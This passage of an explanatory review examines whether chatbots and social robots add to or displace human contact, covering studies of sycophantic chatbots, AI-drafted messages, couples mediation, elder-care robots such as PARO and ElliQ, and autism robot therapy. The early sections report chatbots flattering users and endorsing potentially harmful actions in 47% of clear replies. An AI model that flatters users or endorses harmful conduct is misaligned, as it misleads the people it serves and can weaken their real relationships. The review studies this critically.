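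If criticism caused much of the effect, making a chatbot neutral won't bring many more apologies. A developer who wants more apologies would then need the chatbot to sometimes tell users they were wrong. That is only desirable when the user was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a different and perhaps more worrying harm when they followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were assigned no chatbot. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people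 in their lives.

They didn't spend less time with other people, but that time seemed worse to them. Priya, who sometimes interrupts and has bad days, has to compete with a chatbot that does neither. A shorter experiment with 592 people is consistent with this. After talking through a problem with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when they had a friend or relative in mind rather than a partner.

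People who feel they have talked about a problem enough are less likely to ring a friend about it, so relief from an evening's chat could reduce contact. There is some direct evidence that a chat can leave people feeling this way, but the three-week study didn't find that it reduced contact.

Users are unlikely to correct this themselves. When 500 people tried all three of Ibrahim's chatbots without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. People who preferred the challenging one tended to say its advice was more objective. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also rated the agreeable replies as better and were more inclined to come back.

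### Help with wording

An AI system can help someone write their next message rather than judge a quarrel. Because one person still sends the message to another, this is one of the more direct ways to affect a relationship.

Suggested replies, the short answers that email and messaging apps let people send with a single tap, are the simplest kind of AI help with conversation. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments on them. The suggestions made people write faster and use more positive language, and conversation partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people gave their partners worse ratings when they suspected them of using the suggestions. Suggested replies may therefore benefit a sender only if the other person doesn't suspect their use.

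Other tools work on a draft, as the assistant in Argyle and colleagues' political conversations did. Sharma and colleagues developed HAILEY, which gives feedback to volunteers as they write replies on TalkLife, a site where people support each other with mental health problems. According to Hatch and colleagues' summary, 63% of the replies written with its help were rated at least as empathic as replies that people wrote alone. That figure includes ties, and in over a third of cases the unaided reply seemed more empathic. The ratings also don't measure whether the person who asked for support felt any better. Hatch and colleagues mention a similar finding from the workplace, where people preferred thank-you messages written with coaching from ChatGPT.

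Suspicion that AI wrote an apology does so much damage because an apology is partly evidence of effort. Priya learns much less about Owen from his apology if she believes he pressed a button than if she believes he spent half an hour finding the right words, even if the words are the same. Some designers have tried to build effort into messaging. Jiang and colleagues describe Message Builder, an app that requires couples to write longer and longer messages as a sign of care. Its users could find this a burden, and they can easily pad a message to reach the required length.

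Hatch and colleagues' panel suggests how strongly beliefs about who wrote a reply can affect its rating. Replies that people thought a therapist had written scored 29.5 on average, and those they thought ChatGPT had written scored 23.8. That 5.7-point gap is more than three times the gap between replies actually written by therapists and by ChatGPT. Therapists' replies scored lowest, at 22.7, when readers thought ChatGPT had written them. The panel weren't told who wrote each reply, though, so some may have guessed ChatGPT because they disliked what they read.

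In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues told people at random that the same reply came from a person or from an AI. People who believed it came from a person rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted the writer's morals about a point more. So believing that a reply came from an AI was enough to lower trust. The label made no difference to how much the reply swayed them, however, so people can distrust an AI adviser and still be convinced that they were right.

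These experiments used strangers, who had little to judge by except the text. A partner of ten years knows how Owen writes and will probably notice if his style suddenly changes. But she may forgive him, because she knows he finds this hard. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger in established couples. Until someone does, it seems wiser to build tools that help people think about what to say and let them write it themselves, as Jiang's chatbot does when it asks the listener a question and waits.

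### Reading with a parent and child

In dialogic reading, an adult reading to a young child stops to ask questions, such as what a character might do next, and builds on the child's answers. Huili Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots as Conversational Catalysts*, studied robots that joined in this kind of reading at home with more than 70 parent-child pairs over one to two months. They concluded that a robot can help improve the conversation between parent and child.

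A robot that joins a parent and child for reading should avoid taking over the parent's role. If it asks the child all the questions, the child may talk more while the parent gradually does little but turn pages. It would do better to ask the parent something the child also wants to answer, such as "Were you ever lost in a wood?" An evaluation should count the parent's questions to the child and the length of the child's answers, excluding anything either says to the robot. These counts would be most informative on a night when the robot is switched off. Triadic therapy for autistic children also involves a child, an adult and a robot, but it aims to teach the child skills for use elsewhere.

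### When one partner is abusive

All of this assumes that it is good for the two people to talk more openly, but doing so can be dangerous if one abuses the other. Suppose Priya were afraid of Owen, and a chatbot in their shared chat asked what was holding her back from her dream. If she answered honestly, Owen would read it and might punish her for it later. If she lied, the chatbot would summarise the relationship as happy. A mediator that treats both accounts as equally valid, and looks for what each person could do differently, presents violence as a disagreement with two sides.

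The safeguards in Jiang's chatbot protect people from pressure by the chatbot but not by their partner. The chatbot phrases questions as invitations, lets people skip them, and gives no advice about what a couple should decide, but a partner can see in the chat which question someone skipped. The study's entry criteria required that people be willing to share personal thoughts with their partner, and didn't include a question about violence.

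Vowels and colleagues were more careful. They excluded anyone who reported physical harm, threats, or frequent insults, screaming or cursing from a partner, as well as anyone with recent thoughts of suicide, and sent people at high risk links to support services. Of the 615 people who filled in the first questionnaire, 191 were ineligible because of such risks or because they had no particular problem to discuss. Excluding people at risk was right for a trial, but it means the results don't show how they would fare with an open app, which would let them in.

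Amanda did poorly on the few warning signs that got through. The researchers found three conversations in which a therapist should have checked on the user's safety, and Amanda did so in one. It didn't follow up when one person described severe anxiety and low self-esteem, or when another said they felt like "just giving up". None of the three was about violence, but a chatbot that misses these signs can hardly be trusted to respond well when a user mentions in passing that her partner checks her phone. Vowels and colleagues suggest adding a second AI system that only looks for risk and can take over the conversation.

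Private advice has a similar problem, because the person asking may be the abuser. Cheng and colleagues gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including relational harm, and the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. An abuser who asks whether he was right to lock his wife out needs to hear that he wasn't. But a chatbot that pushes every user to apologise would be just as bad for his wife if she asked whether she had provoked him. Cheng and colleagues count willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome, but it is good only when repair is safe.

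People can say things in a private conversation that they couldn't say in front of their partner. A system for couples could therefore ask each person alone about fear, threats and control before offering a joint session, as a human counsellor might. If either person's answers raise concern, the system shouldn't begin the session or reveal why, because telling one partner that the other's answers prevented it could put the other in danger. It would need to give a routine reason that it also sometimes gives to couples whose answers raise no concern. This safeguard fails if one partner is holding the other's phone.

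## Do robots in elder care lead to more contact with people?

Many older people who live alone have lost a partner, friends and the ability to drive, and care home residents may sit every day beside people they never speak to. A robot can increase their contact with people only if it leads to conversations that wouldn't otherwise happen.

A robot could increase older people's contact with others by giving residents something to gather round and talk about. It could also pass messages between people, for example by speaking aloud what a daughter has typed on her phone. Or it could be a companion that chats with its owner and sometimes suggests a call or a visit. Most trials of these robots measured how people felt and didn't count their conversations with others. The best count comes from a Japanese trial of a robot that passes on messages, in which loneliness fell but contact with friends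 and relatives hardly changed.

### A seal in the day room

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed PARO, a 57-centimetre robot shaped like a baby seal, on the principles of animal therapy. It moves its flippers, blinks and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it, but it can't talk. That may help residents talk to each other, because if one of them wonders aloud whether the seal is cold, only another person can answer.

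Cory Kidd, Will Taggart and Sherry Turkle reported in 2006 that PARO increased social interaction in nursing homes, and more so when carers or researchers joined in. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* (Lu, Lan and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar finding from Norway, where 23 people with dementia smiled and laughed at each other more when they used PARO in group activities.

Randomised trials have mostly tested outcomes other than contact with people. A review by Lu and colleagues found 13 papers on randomised trials of companion robots for people with dementia, all of which included PARO. The table sorts the papers by the results the review lists.

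| Results listed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only symptoms and health, such as mood, agitation, quality of life, sleep or physical activity | 8 |
| Behaviour during sessions, such as touching, looking at or talking to the robot | 4 |
| Talking to a particular group of people | 1 |

Several of these papers seem to describe the same participants, so there were probably only nine separate trials. The exception in the last row took place partly in dementia day centres in New Zealand, where people who spent time with PARO talked to staff more than those who had standard care. That comparison involved only 24 people. None of the 13 papers clearly reports that residents talked more to each other.

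In the three trials that measured agitation comparably, with 214 participants, agitation fell by 0.37 standard deviations more with the PARO robot than without it. A calmer resident may be easier to sit with, but agitation scores could also fall because a resident has become quieter and speaks to nobody.

Inoue, Kono and colleagues came close to directly testing the shared object in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026). In six Japanese group homes for people with dementia, staff put PARO robots on the central table of the day room for an hour, one for every four or five participants. They announced that PARO was there, then stepped in only if someone needed help reaching it or kept it to themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each home to do this once or three times a week for a month.

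The researchers audio-recorded these sessions and could have counted how often residents spoke to each other, but they used the recordings only to check how the sessions went. They measured the effect with a questionnaire on which the chief care worker rated 12 symptoms, such as agitation, anxiety and sleep problems, for severity and for the burden on carers. Among the 85 residents in the analysis, burden fell by 3.3 points more with three sessions a week than with one, on a scale that runs to 60. Severity fell by 2.0 points more, which wasn't statistically significant.

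The trial provides little evidence on how PARO compares with other activities, because every home had the robot. An hour at the same table with tea and a photograph album might have worked as well. The care workers who filled in the questionnaires knew how often their home used PARO. The homes with three sessions also had lower burden scores from the start (5.8 against 9.5). The pandemic stopped the trial well short of its planned 147 participants. PARO's developer, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper but took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting or analysing the data.

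Keeping staff out made sense for a test of the robot alone, but it removed what had strengthened the social effect in Kidd's study. Inoue and colleagues cite earlier research in which carers' involvement made robots more effective. A home that wants its residents to talk to each other would probably do better to have someone sit at the table with them.

### A robot that speaks other people's messages

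In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested a small talking robot called BOCCO emo with 73 people over 65 who lived alone in or near Tokyo and had scored as lonely on a short questionnaire. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and all but four were women.

A participant could speak to the robot at any hour, and it sent the recording to a trained operator. The operator wrote a reply for the robot to speak aloud. Relatives could also type messages on their phones for the robot to speak. Software handled the morning and evening greetings, quizzes, and reminders about medicines and meals. Participants averaged about five and a half exchanges a day with the robot.

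Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 36 people to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without it. The second group could borrow one afterwards. The table gives average scores before and after the four weeks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These are roughly the values consistent with the data.

| | With the robot | Without the robot | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
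| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Well-being (0 to 25) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell by about 0.28 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the big chatbot trials but still fairly small. There was no significant difference in depression, trust in other people or how often participants laughed.

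Contact with friends, neighbours and relatives barely changed, but the interval is wide enough that the robot could have added or removed nearly eight contacts a month, about a fifth of what people had. Participants reported how often they met people or talked to them by phone, email or fax, so their answers may not have included messages sent through the robot, such as one from a granddaughter. Murayama and Takase also write that they collected no data on how often participants had contact with others, even though they report these figures.

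Participants' comments suggest that the robot connected some of them with people. An 89-year-old woman was happy to talk with her daughter and grandchildren through it. Another participant showed it to her friends, which gave them something to talk about, much as PARO might for residents. But only five of the 42 comments the researchers classified were about social life, while 17 were about reassurance and company from the robot.

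The trial can't show that an AI reduced anyone's loneliness, because trained people working shifts wrote the robot's replies. Some participants said this made the conversations feel authentic. The robot therefore did increase contact with people if paid strangers count, but none of the trial's questions about contact covered them. The result is consistent with the trial of first-term students, in which texting a stranger reduced loneliness but a supportive chatbot did not.

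Murayama and Takase expect their findings to carry over to robots that generate their own replies, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. This is a weak argument, since people can describe two products in the same way and benefit from only one. A trial could test their expectation by giving one group a robot with human operators and another group the same robot with a language model. The effect of the operators is also uncertain, because the comparison group got nothing, so some of the improvement may have come from the quizzes, the reminders or the novelty of having a robot.

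*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) is a follow-up analysis of which participants improved most. It covers the 67 people who either had the robot during the trial or borrowed it afterwards. Loneliness scores fell by 2.6 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13.

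People who had less contact with others beforehand improved more. The analysis grouped them by whether they had at least four contacts a week, one to three, or less than one, and scores fell by an extra 2.1 points with each step down. Someone in the lowest group would therefore be expected to improve by about 4.3 points more than someone in the highest. If the robot caused this difference, it would make sense to offer such robots first to the most isolated people, who also have the least human contact to lose.

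However, this analysis had no comparison group, and Murayama and Takase present the result only as a hypothesis for future trials. Another of their estimates is hard to reconcile with the trial. After adjusting for differences between people, they found that those who got the robot straight away improved by 3.2 points less than those who waited. But loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the group that got it straight away, and the overall average fall of 2.6 implies a fall of only about 1.5 in the group that waited, so before adjustment the first group improved by about 2.2 points more. Adjustment can reverse a comparison, but a swing of more than five points is a reason to be cautious about their other estimates too.

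Older people can also use smart speakers to contact family. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study by Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone were to use an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day. One man used it to video-call his niece, whom he hadn't seen for a long time. Over three months, loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among people whose Echo had a screen for video. Calls may have helped more than jokes and games did, but Bennett doesn't give the number of calls or mention a group without a speaker, so the fall could have other causes.

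Telepresence robots let a relative appear on the robot's screen and steer it around the room during a call. *Telepresence Robot Intervention to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation in Older Adults* (2022) describes a planned study of one such robot with older people living at home. The study will not use random assignment, so it will be hard to separate the robot's effect from the effect of the attention that families give to a new device.

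### ElliQ's principle and its publicity

ElliQ is mainly a companion. It senses its surroundings with a camera and microphone and starts conversations. Software chooses what to suggest and when, based on the owner's habits, mood and earlier responses. ElliQ might suggest a quiz, a breathing exercise or a video call. It best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), but these people may have few others to call.

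The robot ElliQ can put its owner in touch with other people. Fortune (2023) reported that when a recently widowed owner fell, unhurt, ElliQ heard her call out and rang her neighbour, then her daughter. But she also valued having ElliQ to talk to in the months after her husband's death. The maker's ethics code is meant to stop that kind of company from replacing contact with people.

Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI* includes a principle called "Human connection first", under which AIs "should actively strengthen and support human to human relationships, not replace them". As part of this principle, the company commits to creating opportunities for users to interact with other people and to limiting the robot's "overtures for interaction with the user on a daily basis".

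An overture is a conversation that ElliQ starts, for example by asking its owner how she slept. The code doesn't say how many overtures a day are allowed, and it sets no limit on conversations that the owner starts. Berlinger and colleagues draw the broader lesson from the code that developers should limit the time users spend with a companion robot, but the principle's wording doesn't go that far.

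The company might want to limit how often ElliQ starts conversations even if it didn't care about human contact, because a limit could keep people who dislike being prompted from unplugging the robot. Some early users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ prompted them several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found robots that start conversations intrusive or patronising.

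Berlinger and colleagues' paper is a useful guide to the company's intentions, but it is not independent evidence that ElliQ behaves as intended. Its seven authors include the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, and its product lead, Gili Ilan, and two of the seven had drafted or contributed to the documents it analyses. The paper examines what the company wrote about the robot and doesn't measure how owners' relationships changed.

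The publicity for ElliQ emphasises how much people use it. According to Hoodline (2026), a New York State summary puts use at about 37 interactions and 23 minutes a day, or around 37 seconds per interaction. That leaves plenty of time for visitors, so frequent use needn't reduce contact with people. But a robot that got its owner out to see friends might well record fewer interactions.

Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) reports that 75% of interactions with its robot, ElliQ, relate to social, physical or mental well-being. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, puts companionship at 50% of use and health and wellness at 24%. Together these make 74%, so the 75% probably includes a lot of chatting with the robot. The company could presumably also count the calls that ElliQ set up with other people.

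### Where the 95% comes from

In August 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging and the robot's maker issued a press release, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics, 2023). The headline suggests that people's loneliness fell by 95%. The company later explained the figure by listing how often people used the robot.

The figure is almost certainly the percentage of people who felt less lonely. Two weeks after the press release, *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog, reported that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the people who answered a survey. According to Broadbent and colleagues, the state's figure came from 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also in the company's survey. Counted this way, the result would be a "100% reduction" even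 if all 107 had felt only very slightly less lonely.

The company gave its survey to 278 users who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, and 173 answered. The survey therefore left out anyone who gave up on ElliQ in the first month. Those who answered had also used the robot on more days than those who didn't, so they probably liked it more.

ElliQ itself presented the survey's questions, including whether people felt less lonely with the robot. WAMC (2023) reported that some owners consider ElliQ their best friend, so they may have found it awkward to tell ElliQ that it hadn't helped.

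In Broadbent and colleagues' paper, only 80% of the same 173 people agreed or strongly agreed that ElliQ's presence made them less lonely. The company's 95.9% may include people who agreed only somewhat. On the paper's question about quality of life, counting "somewhat better" raises the proportion who reported an improvement from 74% to 90%. The 80% also leaves out people who ignored the survey. If none of them felt less lonely, the proportion among all 278 would be 50%, and if all of them did, it would be 87%.

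The survey also didn't measure how lonely people were before ElliQ arrived, and it had no similar group without the robot for comparison. A new widow whose grief has eased after nine months may credit the robot. 56% of respondents agreed that ElliQ helped them connect with other people. This is the survey's closest measure of facilitation, but it doesn't show whether anyone had more calls or visits than before.

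The survey was not a randomised trial, though some descriptions make it sound like one. Andruszkiewicz calls the respondents a "randomized group of users", which presumably means the company picked at random whom to ask. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none. In the same article, Elizabeth Broadbent says that the study was run mainly by the company and that a randomised trial would be the next step. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Intuition Robotics.

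News outlets still repeat the claim. Small (2026) writes in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that ElliQ is "reducing loneliness by 95%", and Hoodline gives a similar figure.

Researchers had already run a randomised trial of ElliQ. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* is the registry entry for a trial that began in March 2019 at a Canadian centre for older people and a partner in San Francisco. The trial assigned people aged 70 or over who lived alone to either have ElliQ for eight weeks or wait eight weeks to get it. The researchers planned to measure loneliness and social isolation, and to ask relatives and friends how ElliQ's messaging function affected the way they kept in touch.

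This trial could have shown whether ElliQ increases contact with people. The registry lists it as completed with 54 participants, about half the number planned, and gives no results. A trial of that size could reliably have detected only a large effect. Broadbent and colleagues don't mention the trial in their 2024 paper, which calls for randomised trials. The results may have appeared somewhere less visible, but the company relies on the survey in its publicity.

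### Do robots excuse cuts in human care?

Critics also worry that friends, relatives and carers might come to believe that a robot is meeting an older person's social needs, and so spend less time with that person. Smithsonian Magazine quotes this warning from a 2020 paper in Ethics and Information Technology. An older person could lose contact with people in this way without ever choosing the robot over them.

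Greg Olsen, who runs New York's Office for the Aging, says that ElliQ isn't meant to replace human contact but, according to WAMC, he has also called it cost-effective compared with other efforts to help older people. Someone who believes both this and the inflated 95% claim could reasonably move money from a home-visiting scheme to robots, which could reduce human contact. There is no evidence here that New York has done so.

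In the BOCCO emo trial, relatives could message through the robot, which offers a little evidence on whether families then feel that this is enough and stop calling. On average, participants' contact with other people didn't fall. But four weeks is a short time for a family to change its habits, and the trial couldn't rule out a loss of seven contacts a month. It also doesn't support using robots to save on staff, since its operators worked in shifts around the clock.

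In Inoue's trial in group homes, staff felt less burdened when residents had PARO more often. Inoue and colleagues suggest that this could leave carers with more energy and patience for residents. A manager could also conclude that the home needs fewer carers. The trial did not measure staff numbers or how long carers spent with each resident.

Japanese care homes struggle to recruit and keep staff, and the government promotes robots partly for that reason. If a home can't fill a post, residents may spend time with PARO that they would otherwise have spent alone. But a home that has robots may try less hard to fill the post.

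People leaving hospital face a similar risk, because they go from seeing nurses every day to being at home, perhaps alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) covers 32 studies of AI and related technology for older people. Those on the move from hospital to home rarely treated loneliness as a main outcome. A health service that replaced a nurse's follow-up visits with an AI system could have figures on symptoms and readmissions without knowing whether its patients had become lonelier.

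Older people disagree about robots. In a study that the University of Melbourne describes, some liked the idea of a robot such as ElliQ for conversation and help with tasks, and some were delighted by robot animals. The researchers, Simon Coghlan and Jenny Waycott, caution that others may reject robot company altogether. For those people, replacing a visitor with a robot would be a loss even if the robot worked as advertised.

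Care homes already have staff rotas, and many keep a visitors' book. Researchers could use these to check whether carers' hours or family visits fall after a robot arrives, but none of the trials described here did.

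## Do social skills practised with a machine carry over to people?

A therapist who uses a robot with an autistic child hopes that the child will eventually do without it, so the child's skills need to carry over to parents, teachers and other children. Many studies show that autistic children enjoy robots and respond to them, but far fewer have tested the children with a person and no robot. Those tests suggest that a narrow skill can carry over to playing with a researcher or talking with a job coach, but there is little evidence so far that this leads to friendships.

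### Why a robot might help

Suppose Leo, who is nine and autistic, wants to join in with the other boys but often talks over them. If he practises with his aunt, she words the same question differently each time, jokes without smiling and gets bored by the fifth attempt. A robot can repeat a question in the same voice, with the same gesture, for as long as he likes. Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) write in *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* that robots offer consistent, simplified interaction that may cause less distress than dealing with people. Many children also like robots enough to keep practising.

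The same features could prevent carry-over. Meng, Sun and colleagues call this the predictability trade-off in *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026). A partner that never surprises Leo is easy to be with, but he needs to learn to cope with people who surprise him. He could become very good at taking turns with a machine that always waits for him to finish, and still talk over the boys at school.

Early research couldn't show whether social skills practised with a robot carry over to people. Most studies lasted tens of minutes, often with five children or fewer, and looked only at how the children behaved towards the robot. Many children behaved more appropriately with a robot than with their peers or caregivers. For the skills to carry over, they would have to behave as well with people as they did with the robot.

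Some recent work still focuses on outcomes other than carry-over to people. *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* (Benedicto-Rodríguez, Bellon-Berna and Ferrández, 2025) looked mainly at children's emotions and at how closely families followed the treatment. Children picked a face to show how they felt before and after each session with the robot Pepper. Most picked the happiest face both times, which is little evidence of how they got on with anyone at home.

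### A month with a robot at home

The best-known attempt to test carry-over comes from Yale. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, put a robot in the homes of autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month, and twelve families finished the study. The robot was an early version of Jibo, a tabletop device with animated eyes and a rotating body. It sat beside a touchscreen and ran without an operator.

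For up to half an hour a day, the child and a caregiver sat in front of the robot together. This triadic interaction was designed to get the child and caregiver to engage with each other. In a game called Rocket, the child builds a rocket on the screen while the caregiver looks away. The screen then clears, and the child has to explain to the caregiver how to build the same rocket. They win if the two rockets match. The child has to understand that the caregiver hasn't seen the rocket, and then describe it in words. The robot keeps time and encourages them. In some other games, such as House, the child plays with the robot instead.

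The robot also used its gaze to guide the child's. When the child looked at the robot, it turned to the screen, and once the child had followed, it turned to the caregiver to encourage the child to look there too. This involves joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as someone else in response to them, as when a boy follows his father's gaze to a dog. Scassellati and colleagues consider joint attention the foundation for skills such as holding a conversation and seeing another person's point of view.

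Children moved up a difficulty level if they got more than 75% of the answers right, moved down if they got less than 25% right, and otherwise stayed at the same level. By the last session, every child had reached the top level of House, but only 58% had reached the top level of Rocket, the game that depended on explaining something to the caregiver.

Getting better at the games doesn't show that a child's skills carry over to people, so a researcher also tested joint attention while playing with the child without the robot. The researcher included six prompts in the play, for example to see whether the child would follow a glance or respond to their name.

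| When | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| The day it arrived | 15.7 |
| The last day with it | 20.9 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.2 |

The scores rose by 5.2 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations, during the month with the robot, after falling slightly in the month before. A month after the robot left, about half of the gain remained, and the difference from the day it arrived was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083). These averages cover only nine children, because the researchers left out two with missing data and one who was too young for the test. That is too few to tell whether half the gain lasted or none of it did.

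A study this small can show that something is possible, and these children did behave differently with a person when the robot wasn't there, which earlier studies had rarely shown. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the robot was responsible. The children may have improved partly because they had taken the test before, although their scores didn't rise in the month before the robot came. They also spent half an hour on most days playing with a caregiver who had no other tasks. The same games on a screen, or even building bricks and a kitchen timer, might have worked as well. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's effect from that of the games.

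Caregivers also reported more eye contact and conversation, with them and with other people. But they had sat through the sessions and may have been looking for improvement.

The study shows how hard it is to design for a whole family. Brothers and sisters kept wanting to join in, so the researchers gave them robotic toys to stop them interrupting. That made sense for the study, but siblings who want to play are the kind of people the child was learning to play with.

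### What the caregivers did

The original study included little information about how child and caregiver behaved during the sessions. In *Gaze Behavior During a Long-Term, In-Home, Social Robot Intervention*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati (2025) used software to work out who was looking at what in 156 hours of the study's recordings, from 13 children by their count.

Children turned towards their caregivers and made eye contact with them more often in the last week than in the first. The robot's gaze seemed to help, since a child who had just seen it turn to the caregiver tended to make longer eye contact with the caregiver. But the games held most of the children's attention. Their looks at the screen lasted 71 seconds on average, compared with about four seconds for looks at the caregiver.

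Caregivers changed in the opposite direction, looking less at their children and more at the robot as the month went on. They may have had less to do, since they also reported that the children needed less prompting. Or they may have started leaving the session to the robot, which would be worrying because the caregiver will still be there when the robot has gone. All of this happened with the robot in the room, so it shows how the sessions worked and isn't further evidence of carry-over.

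Other studies of parents in robot sessions are inconclusive. *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention* (Piccolo, De Domenico and colleagues, 2024) found ten, three of them randomised. In one, 16 autistic children were about equally engaged whether or not a parent came along. In another, with toddlers who weren't autistic, parents looked at their child more when the pair played with a robot than when they played with a tablet. A robot may therefore make it easier than a screen does for parents to engage with their child, but the Yale children had both a robot and a screen.

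### Taking the robot away

Families in the Yale study had the robot for a month and could use it for only one session of at most 30 minutes a day. Families who buy a robot have no such limits. Meng and colleagues studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already used Qrobot, a robot sold to the public. They randomly assigned families either to keep it or to give it up for eight weeks, much as Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users go without AI assistants.

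Children who kept the robot became less anxious. Those who gave it up made larger gains in social motivation, in understanding emotions, and in empathic behaviour towards caregivers and other children. In interviews, caregivers of children who gave up the robot described them turning back towards people, while caregivers of children who kept it described social lives centred on the robot.

The trial by Meng and colleagues is the most direct evidence that a robot can hold back a child's dealings with people, even one that the child enjoys and finds calming. But the trial was small, and the caregivers knew whether the robot had gone. The researchers didn't log how much anyone used the robot, so they can't tell whether it took time away from people. Parents may also have caused the gains by making a point of playing with their child once the robot was gone.

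The two home studies may have had different results because their robots were used differently. The Yale children lost ground after their robot was removed, while the children in Meng's study improved. The Yale robot spent its half-hour sessions getting a child to do things with a caregiver, and part of what the child had learned may have faded once the practice stopped. Meng's robot was there all day as a companion, so removing it left a gap for people to fill. If this is right, a robot should run the practice and then hand it over to the family before it is removed. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend planned endings and prompts that pass the child on to a person. But no one has yet compared a robot that does this with one that doesn't.

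### Robot against therapist, or robot against nothing

Larger and better-controlled studies have mostly tested robots in clinics. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, June 2026) combined randomised trials of many kinds of care robots. Five of the trials, with 151 autistic children in total, measured social and communication skills. On average, children in the robot groups scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison groups, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, which includes zero.

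An effect of 0.45 would move a child from the middle of the group to ahead of about 67% of the others. At the bottom of the interval, the same child would end up ahead of only 30%, and at the top, ahead of 92%. So the trials are consistent with robots doing some harm, making no difference or helping a great deal. The result doesn't show that robots don't work, but quoting the 0.45 alone leaves out most of what the analysis found.

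The interval is this wide because the trials were small, about 30 children each, and disagreed with each other. Kim and Jeon also used a cautious method that allows for how little five results reveal about the spread of results in general:

0.45 ± 2.78 × 0.35 = −0.52 to 1.42

The standard error, 0.35, measures the uncertainty in the average. The more familiar multiplier of 1.96, which suits a large number of trials, would give an interval of −0.24 to 1.14, which also includes zero.

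The confidence interval is for the average effect across trials, but a clinic deciding whether to buy a robot needs to know what effect to expect with its own children and staff. Kim and Jeon's prediction interval for a new setting runs from −1.66 to 2.56, which rules out almost nothing. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

The five trials also measured quite different things.

| What the trial measured | Result |
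|---|---|
| How often children engaged in joint attention | Robot group ahead by 1.07 standard deviations |
| Use of gestures | Robot group ahead by 1.07 |
| Social responsiveness and starting interactions | Robot group ahead by 0.52, on the borderline of significance |
| A clinical rating of autism traits | Both groups improved, no significant difference |
| How often children made eye contact | Similar improvement with a robot and with a therapist |

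The largest effects were on specific behaviours that robots can drill, and an overall rating of the child showed no clear advantage. This is what we would expect if practice improves little beyond the behaviour practised, though five trials are too few to establish it. Kim and Jeon consider it unresolved whether gains made with a robot carry over to people.

Another problem is the choice of comparison group. If robot sessions and sessions with a therapist both raised children's scores by half a standard deviation more than no treatment would, a trial of the robot against a waiting list would find an effect of 0.5, and a trial against the therapist would find 0. Both results would be right, but their average, 0.25, would show neither whether the sessions help nor whether the robot does better than a person. Kim and Jeon's rules allowed both kinds of trial.

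Finding no difference between practice with a machine and sessions with a therapist can be good news, but only if the therapist's sessions work. Therapists are scarce and expensive, so a cheaper method that works equally well would reach more children.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials. In the first, 69 children with an average age of four received either twelve sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic or the conventional treatment. In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up for schools and homes. Robot-assisted therapy and standard treatment had equivalent outcomes in both trials, and children in the first were more engaged with the robot.

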